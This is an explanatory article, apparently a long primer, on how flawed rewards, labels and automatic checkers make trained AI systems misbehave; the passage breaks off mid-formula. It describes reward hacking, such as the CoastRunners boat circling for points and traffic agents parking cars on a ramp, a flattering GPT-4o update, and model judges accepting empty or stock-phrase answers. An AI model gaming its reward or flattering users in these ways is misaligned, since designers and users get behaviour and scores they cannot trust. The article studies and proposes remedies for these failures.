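# Misspecified rewards and biased training labels: how human errors in training make AI systems misbehave

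## How rewards and labels shape what a model does

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the signal that trains an AI system and what the system's designers want it to do. Developers train a modern AI system rather than program its behaviour line by line. They start with a model, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers little by little until the model's outputs score well on some signal. People supply the signal either by writing a reward function, which is a rule that turns behaviour into a score, or by giving labels, which are judgments such as "this email is spam" or "this answer is better than that one". The people who give labels are called raters. A mistake in the rule or the labels shapes the numbers just as correct information does, and the trained model may reproduce the mistake wherever people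 use it.

*AI Safety 101*, an online primer, retells a story about the same problem in a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and got heaps of nails no bigger than thumbtacks. They then rewarded total weight, and got lumps of steel that were just as useless. The planners wanted usable nails, and a score that ranked the factory's output exactly by that standard would be the intended reward. Nobody ever has the intended reward in full. The count and the weight were proxy rewards, which are scores used in place of the intended reward because they can be computed. The primer uses the story to illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

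### Training on labels

Supervised learning is the simplest way to train on human judgments. Each example pairs an input with the label that a person gave it, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to that label. A spam filter learns this way from emails that people have sorted. If the sorters labeled every newsletter as spam, the filter will do the same, and its predictions will be scored as correct during training because they match the labels.

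Chat assistants go through a version of this. Their developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in vast amounts of web text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no habit of answering. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such a model might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since a list of questions is plausible text. The developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Only the words of the response count towards the training score, so the model learns to produce whatever the writers put into their responses, including padding and wrong facts. Lambert notes that later stages can make up for some noise in these examples.

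### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a number, the reward, instead of being shown the right output. Training then makes outputs that received high rewards more likely. In this setting the model is usually called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output or action.

Lambert illustrates the loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F by switching a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, it settles on a sensible policy, such as heating when the room is below 70°F. The example also shows how easily a written reward leaves things out. A policy that switched the heater on and off every few seconds could earn the full reward, so an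 owner who minds the noise or the wear on the heater would have to include that in the reward.

For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer, which usually receives a single reward. When a program can check whether an answer is right, as with a maths problem that has a known result or code that must pass tests, developers let that program, called a verifier, assign the reward. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used this method on only about 10,000 prompts, at the end of a longer training process. DeepSeek used it on a much larger scale to train R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. Verifiers replace human raters, but human error remains because people write the tests and answer keys, and verifiers do sometimes accept bad answers and reject good ones.

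### Training on comparisons

No program can check whether a poem is good or whether advice to a nervous speaker is kind, so the standard approach is to train models on human judgments, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work starts from. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on written examples, trained a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

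The second model is the reward model, and its raw material is comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers borrow a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, the formula becomes

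P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. The penalty is about 0.13 when the model already scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. In the second case, training changes the scores a good deal.

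Each comparison records very little information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Some early projects asked raters to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced that rating to a yes or no before training. The training formula also leaves out the rater's reason, so choosing an answer because it was true counts the same as choosing it because it was long.

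In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally hold the policy back with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π₀ the starting model, and E an average over the prompts and the answers that the policy writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically. An answer that the policy writes a hundred times as often as the starting model did contributes log 100, or about 4.6, and the developer's choice of β determines how many points of reward this subtracts. Developers include the penalty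 because the reward model learned from a limited range of text and its scores become unreliable far from that text. The penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so a false answer that the starting model was already likely to give receives no extra penalty.

Best-of-N selection applies a reward model without retraining the policy. A program samples N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often use it in place of reinforcement learning because it is simple and because increasing N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

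### Random and systematic error

People introduce errors into this process by writing the wrong rule, as the planners did with their nail count, or by misjudging outputs, as when a rater picks the more confident of two answers without noticing that it is false. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for a separate problem, in which the signal is right but the model learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward on the training examples. Correcting the rule or the labels would not help in that case, because neither was wrong.

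It matters a lot whether mistakes in judgments follow a pattern. A teacher marking essays will sometimes add up the points wrongly. These errors are random because they don't depend on anything about the essay, except perhaps its true quality. If the teacher gives higher marks for neat handwriting, the error is systematic, and is usually called bias, because it depends on something unrelated to the essay's quality.

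Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random label errors shrink the measured gap between two answers but don't reverse their order, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B, so raters choose it 73% of the time. If one label in five then flips at random, the recorded choices favour A only 64% of the time, and a reward model fitted to many of them will put the gap at about 0.57 points instead of 1.

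Suppose raters never make careless mistakes but unintentionally give the longer answer an extra point. If answer B is longer than answer A but half a point worse, they will choose B about 62% of the time, and the reward model will fit their choices best by adding a point for length. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of this unwanted bonus more precise. A policy trained on the resulting scores then earns the bonus for longer answers on any subject, even where every rater would have wanted a short one.

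Experiments suggest that reward models can still improve with more data when some of the labels are randomly wrong. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its scores counted as the intended, or "gold", reward. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In one set of runs, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% differed from the error-free labels. The highest achievable gold reward still grew with the number of comparisons along roughly the same curve, but the points fit it less closely. For the smallest model, the curve accounted for 95% of the variation instead of 99%. The researchers suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out.

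This test was lenient because the noise had exactly the form that the reward model's training assumes, and it fell most often on pairs that were close in quality, where a wrong label does the least harm. Human raters get tired, misread instructions and share tastes, so their errors may not follow this pattern. The experiment did not include systematic error, and it is weak evidence of how many real labels can be wrong before training suffers.

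### Optimisation pressure

How much a flaw in the proxy matters also depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection drives the policy towards high-scoring outputs. Suppose a teacher favours neat handwriting when he marks essays. Pupils who have never met him will gain or lose a few marks by luck. But a cram school that has studied ten years of his marked scripts will drill its pupils in handwriting, which may make their essays worse.

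Researchers commonly measure optimisation pressure by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, the conventional figure is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and about 8 for the best of 8,192. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this measure in an earlier experiment of the same design, with a fixed gold reward model in place of humans. As pressure rose, the gold reward at first climbed, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then fell while the proxy score kept improving. This is over-optimisation, and it happened even though the labels contained no deliberate mistakes. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons has some errors anyway, and enough pressure will favour answers that it scores too highly.

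Aouad and colleagues show that, in a simplified model, such training can raise the intended reward by at most roughly a constant times √min(K, log M), where K is the divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes log M, allowing more divergence does not raise this limit and risks doing harm. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The result assumes bell-shaped rewards and comparisons chosen without knowledge of which answers are good, so it is better read as a guide to how the gain depends on K and M than as a limit for any real system.

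It is less clear whether the KL penalty does more than slow the policy's divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, but he cites no measurement. Most RLHF implementations use the penalty anyway.

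### Several signals at once

Developers rarely use one of the methods above alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with "reward signals from a variety of sources". These signals include whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour, and OpenAI says each one "has its quirks". The final stage of DeepSeek R1's training likewise combined checkers for reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

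In some newer training recipes, developers train several specialist models, each with its own examples and rewards, and then train one final model to match them all. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. A badly written test in the coding specialist's reward and a shared taste among the raters for another specialist can both affect the final model, which makes it hard to trace a fault to its source. Early chat models hedged, apologised too much and pandered to users, and Lambert still considers it an open question which training errors cause which of these habits.

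## Errors in reward functions written by hand

Errors are easiest to trace in reward functions written by hand, because the rules are short enough to read and compare with the behaviour they produced. The best-known example is a boat that learned not to finish a race.

### The CoastRunners boat race

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI were training agents (policies that act step by step in an environment) on video games. One of the games was CoastRunners, where most people would say the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that the team assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

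The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

Circling scored higher because the three targets in the lagoon kept reappearing for as long as the boat stayed there, while a boat on the course leaves its targets behind. Any losses from the fires and collisions did not outweigh this advantage. Human players with high scores probably did race well, since they were trying to race, and this may be why the team's assumption looked safe.

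### Four kinds of mistake

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such mistakes into three types. Suppose a city wants self-driving cars to shorten commutes without hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions. In misweighting, the designer includes both aims but puts too little weight on acceleration. In an ontological error, she might reward average speed as a stand-in for short commutes. In an error of scope, she might measure speed only on the highways because sensors are expensive, which can push traffic jams onto local streets. Software tests that try only a few inputs have the same weakness.

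A designer can also leave out a term, as when a reward for lockdown policy counts health and the economy but ignores the political cost. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error, but it can equally be seen as misweighting, with the missing term given a weight of zero.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces misspecified rewards to people's wrong beliefs about what the agent can do and their limited ability to predict the behavior a reward will produce. Both apply to the boat, since nobody on the team seems to have considered the lagoon. More care would help, but it probably wouldn't prevent every error. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to commercial contracts, which routinely leave cases out because writing a complete contract is impossible or too expensive. Businesses often sign an incomplete contract and expect to renegotiate it when they know more.

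### How more capable agents did worse

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards and trained agents on them in four simulators. In one, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In another, it sets lockdown levels for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it plays the Atari game Riverraid. For each faulty reward, the researchers also wrote a second reward to serve as the intended one. They trained each agent on the faulty reward alone and scored it on both.

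They wanted to see how agents trained on a faulty reward behave as they become more capable. They mostly varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did the intended reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
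| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Lockdown | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| Lockdown | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of game score | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

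Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls phase transitions. In the clearest one, the agent controlled cars that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there, which scored better because the other traffic did not slow down. In an invented example with 21 cars, if one car merges and all of them then travel at 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If that car stays on the ramp and the other 20 travel at 30, the average is 28.6. The proxy has no term for commute time, so it does not account for the people in the parked car never getting to work.

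The researchers also varied capability in other ways. With the Riverraid reward that underweights smooth movement, longer training first raised both the proxy and intended rewards and then lowered the intended one, although larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic simulator, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the intended reward. More testing for infections, which gave the lockdown agent better information, tended to reduce the intended reward slightly.

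A designer who checked one of these proxies before training would often have been reassured. When each policy was run 30 times, the proxy and the intended reward were positively correlated in most cases, and the correlation was clearly negative only where average speed replaced commute time at the merge. The correlation was higher early in training than when the proxy score peaked.

Spotting the bad policies afterwards was also difficult. Pan and colleagues tried detectors that compared a policy's action probabilities with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the lockdown task. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, though each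 task had only 10 to 23 policies.

The researchers wrote these proxies to be faulty, so the count of five failures in nine does not estimate how often real rewards fail. The count also depends on which reward they chose as the intended one. In the insulin case, they chose that of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, so the larger networks "failed" by reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar at a higher price. Later researchers used the same simulator with health as the intended reward and cost as the proxy. The networks were also small and ran in simulators, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed cannot be used to predict where a modern language model might change. The experiments do show that a steady trend in the proxy score can hide a sudden change for the worse.

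### How people write rewards

A reward that matches the task exactly is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that rarely succeeds learns almost nothing from it, so designers write denser rewards, which give some points along the way, and adjust them until the agent does what they want.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers design reward functions for self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight publications described their design process to Knox and colleagues. All eight teams had started with a weighted sum of features, such as progress and collisions, then changed the weights or the features by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor (how much less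 a later reward counts), stopping conditions and time step. Readers of the other nine could not have checked the reward for mistakes without writing to the researchers.

Designing a reward function by trial and error can fit it to the training method instead of the task. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ranked reward functions by how well the resulting agents performed the real task. When they changed the learning algorithm, the learning rate or the discount factor, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one. They then asked 30 expert practitioners to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function, and to train the best agent they could. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward function to their algorithm and settings, and most wrote one that failed to capture the task.

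Booth and colleagues blame the second failure on designers' habit of judging each situation and action separately, even though reinforcement learning adds the rewards up. Suppose a robot has to leave a room. Standing by the door seems better than standing in a corner, so the designer gives 1 point for each step spent by the door, and 10 points for leaving. Each number seems sensible separately, but over 100 steps, a robot that waits by the door collects 100 points and one that leaves at once collects 10.

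A designer could catch this mistake by comparing complete runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how closely a reward function matches a person's preferences between behaviors. The robot that waits would rank above the one that leaves, and the designer would see the conflict. The measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

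### When a proxy is safe to optimise

One might hope for a rule that tells designers which simplifications are harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for one. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_intended(π) > J_intended(π′).

J is the total reward that a policy collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted. If the proxy and the intended reward never rank two policies in opposite orders by J, a change of policy that raises J under the proxy can never lower J under the intended reward.

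"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than one the owner prefers. The owner can also ignore small differences in value between rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is unsafe, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, which is worth more to the owner.

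These cases are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the intended reward. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom half the time, averages 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the intended reward.

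Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The reason is easiest to see when the agent can choose at random between policies at the start and then keep to its choice. Two unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy. As the probability of choosing the best one rises from 0 to 1, the score of the mixture rises from the lowest possible to the highest, so every other policy scores the same as some mixture. If a policy scores the same as the 0.4 mixture under the intended reward but the same as the 0.6 mixture under the proxy, then the 0.5 mixture beats it on the intended reward and loses to it on the proxy, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same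 mixture under both rewards, which means that the rewards rank policies identically.

The full proof also covers policies that make a fresh choice at every step, as long as the environment has finitely many states and actions and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The result still holds if the policies are limited to those that score close to the best, or to those that are nearly free of randomness. For a finite list of policies, however, some unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists, provided the policies do not all behave alike.

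The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never come across either policy. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a policy that did so would count against a dishwashing reward. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers had so far usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that simplified rewards are safe, but it gives no estimate of how much damage a particular one will do.

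### What happens to features left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a stronger conclusion. In its model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. The agent's reward is a proxy for these preferences that includes only some of the features. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can grow only if another shrinks. The agent keeps increasing the proxy reward for as long as it can.

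If this process converges, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could score higher by reducing a missing feature further and using the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. Giving a missing feature even a small weight might have preserved some of it.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The system's value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can go below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at about 3.7 each and the other two at 6, a total of about 19.5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, raising them at first increases the total, which peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. The agent keeps going until revenue and engagement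 reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, which leaves the total at about 14.1, well below where it started.

In this version the loss stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. For any given level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. A feature missing from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns, or rising costs, in every feature are typical reasons for the condition to hold.

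Real training often breaks these assumptions. It stops after a limited number of steps, and in the example the first steps were helpful. Improving the rewarded features may also improve the ones left out. In one of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid tests, the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting and left out the game score, but larger networks scored more points because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints. The theorem applies where the missing features compete with the rewarded ones, so a designer has to ask what the agent could use up to raise its reward.

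Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold constant every feature the proxy doesn't mention. If the proxy values the other features correctly, the agent then can't make things worse. The second is for a person to revise the proxy as circumstances change, which guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. Both are hard to put into practice, and the first requires some way of protecting features that nobody has listed.

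### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Some errors enter when designers add points to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat race in these terms, with finishing as the aim and the targets as a shaping reward that made circling the best policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add points without this effect. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ adds

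F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a run, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is every later term, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero at the end of a run or that the run never ends and the potentials are bounded. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy does not change.

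For the boat, the potential could be the fraction of the course completed. The boat would earn points for moving forward and lose them for moving back. If we ignore the discount, it would earn nothing overall for a full circle in the lagoon.

But the formula preserves only which policy is best under the reward it is added to. In CoastRunners the game's score was the whole reward, so circling would have remained the better policy even with a bonus of this form. The designers would first have had to write a reward for finishing. The guarantee also covers only the best possible policy, and an agent that stops learning early may end up with a different one.

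### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers usually choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind. The agent therefore infers which intended rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one for those scenarios. In a new scenario, it plans cautiously, taking all of these possible rewards into account.

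Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot only on grass and gravel, and the robot later meets ice, which the written reward does not cover. An ordinary agent would cross the ice because the reward includes no penalty for doing so. An agent using inverse reward design would be uncertain how the designer felt about ice, and would go round it if the detour were short. The same caution would make it avoid harmless things that the designer never thought of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approximate methods can reduce side effects and reward hacking.

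The choice of test scenarios matters a lot because the agent learns nothing about situations that the designer never considered. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks new driving scenarios for the designer to examine. The method recovered better rewards than choosing scenarios at random or choosing those that looked difficult. One useful scenario it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the self-driving car crash. The experiment used a simulated designer, so it is uncertain how much a real one would gain.

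Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward works well where the designer tested it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that this assumption fails in the environments they took from Pan and colleagues, because the written reward already produces bad behaviour in the training environment.

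### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Developers can also keep a faulty reward but hold the agent close to familiar behaviour, as RLHF does with its KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer who watches ordinary drivers sees that high average speeds go with short commutes. Average speed is a good proxy for commute time among those drivers, but it stops being one when an agent does something they almost never do, such as parking on the ramp forever.

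"Correlated Proxies" defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the intended one over the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less of the intended reward than the base policy does. The researchers tested the definition in five environments, including three of Pan and colleagues' simulators. In all five, the two rewards correlated under the base policy, and optimising the proxy greatly reduced the intended reward.

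From this they derive a lower limit on the gain in intended reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and ρ for the correlation,

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and what it does there. It is the average, under the new policy, of (new frequency ÷ old frequency) − 1. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the intended reward must rise by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25, the intended reward may fall, but by no more than 1.25 standard deviations. The formula does not apply if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

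The penalty used in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is not enough when an agent takes many steps, because small changes add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing the states they lead to for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for a model that holds long conversations or uses tools. The χ² measure also penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy more heavily than KL divergence does. If the new policy does something 100 times as often as the base policy, the KL term is about 4.6 and the χ² term is 99.

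In the insulin simulator, where the intended reward was health, the base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands; higher is better). Training on the proxy with no penalty gave −599.0. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while a χ² penalty on situations and actions gave −47.6. Training directly on the intended reward gave −43.4, so the χ² penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and direct training. In the lockdown simulator, the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the corresponding gap.

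These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they come from whichever of several penalty strengths scored highest on the intended reward. A developer who could measure the intended reward that well would have less need of a proxy. The developer could instead use the theory to choose a strength, but that requires the correlation ρ, which is also unknown without some measurement of the intended reward.

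The approach also needs a base policy good enough to stay near. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties on traffic, lockdowns, insulin and a small gardening game, using weak base policies such as imitations of a few human drivers. They compared the penalties with their own method, which keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. A judge compares runs of the current agent with runs of the base policy, and the correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the written reward scored too highly. This method did better than the penalties, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy was a randomly initialised network.

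The judge was a program that knew the intended reward and made random errors following the Bradley-Terry model, and the main results average only three training runs per method. A human judge in the insulin task would have to compare two records of 5,760 decisions each. Even with the simulated judge, the insulin results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair.

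## Errors in automatic checkers and answer keys

Developers of reasoning and coding models usually have an automatic checker, or verifier, assign the reward, because checking whether a sum is right or a program works is easier than judging whether a car drives well. But people still write the checker's answer keys, tests and grading instructions.

### How a checker trains a model

Many of these models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If three of eight answers pass, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing answer gets a score of about +1.29 and each failing one about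 −0.77. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The simplest checkers compare a final answer with a key or run a program on a set of tests. When neither method works, as with medical advice, a language model judges the answer, often using a rubric, a list of criteria a good answer should meet.

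Answer keys, matching rules, tests and grading rubrics can all contain human errors. A key may include a wrong answer, or a rigid matching rule may reject 0.5 because the key lists 1/2. Tests may omit the input on which a program fails. A medical rubric that gave a point for every possible illness mentioned would favour a long list over a correct diagnosis, even if the judge applied it accurately.

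### How often checkers are wrong

A checker produces a false positive when it rewards a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that which kind a checker tends to make depends mostly on what it tests and who built it.

Rules that match answers to a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the maths answers such rules accepted were right, but that they accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general-science questions. Xu and colleagues re-examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the key only in language, format or notation.

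A checker's settings can also greatly affect which answers it accepts. Xin rewrote answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested them on four configurations of widely used maths checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Xin also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. Answer keys contain errors too. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong.

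Programming tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+ later added about a hundred more per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested programs written by a small untrained model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

Tests for larger tasks also have gaps. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Gupta and Joshi report that Rajan searched for wrong fixes that would pass the benchmark's tests and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Because Rajan was deliberately looking for such fixes, this figure probably overstates how often an ordinary wrong fix would pass.

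Model judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite figures for MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

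Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. When Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Both models date from 2024, so current judges may do better. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make the same mistakes. Kohli estimated that a panel of nine leading models was worth about two independent votes.

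When a judge grades answers against a rubric, errors can come from either the judge or the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical rubrics with a weak judge, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with a strong judge. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric itself rewarded the wrong things.

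Researchers measured most of these rates on fixed collections of answers, but a model's answers change during training. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has yet shown the same decline for checkers that have a key.

### How random errors weaken the learning signal

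Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose the errors are random, so that they depend only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

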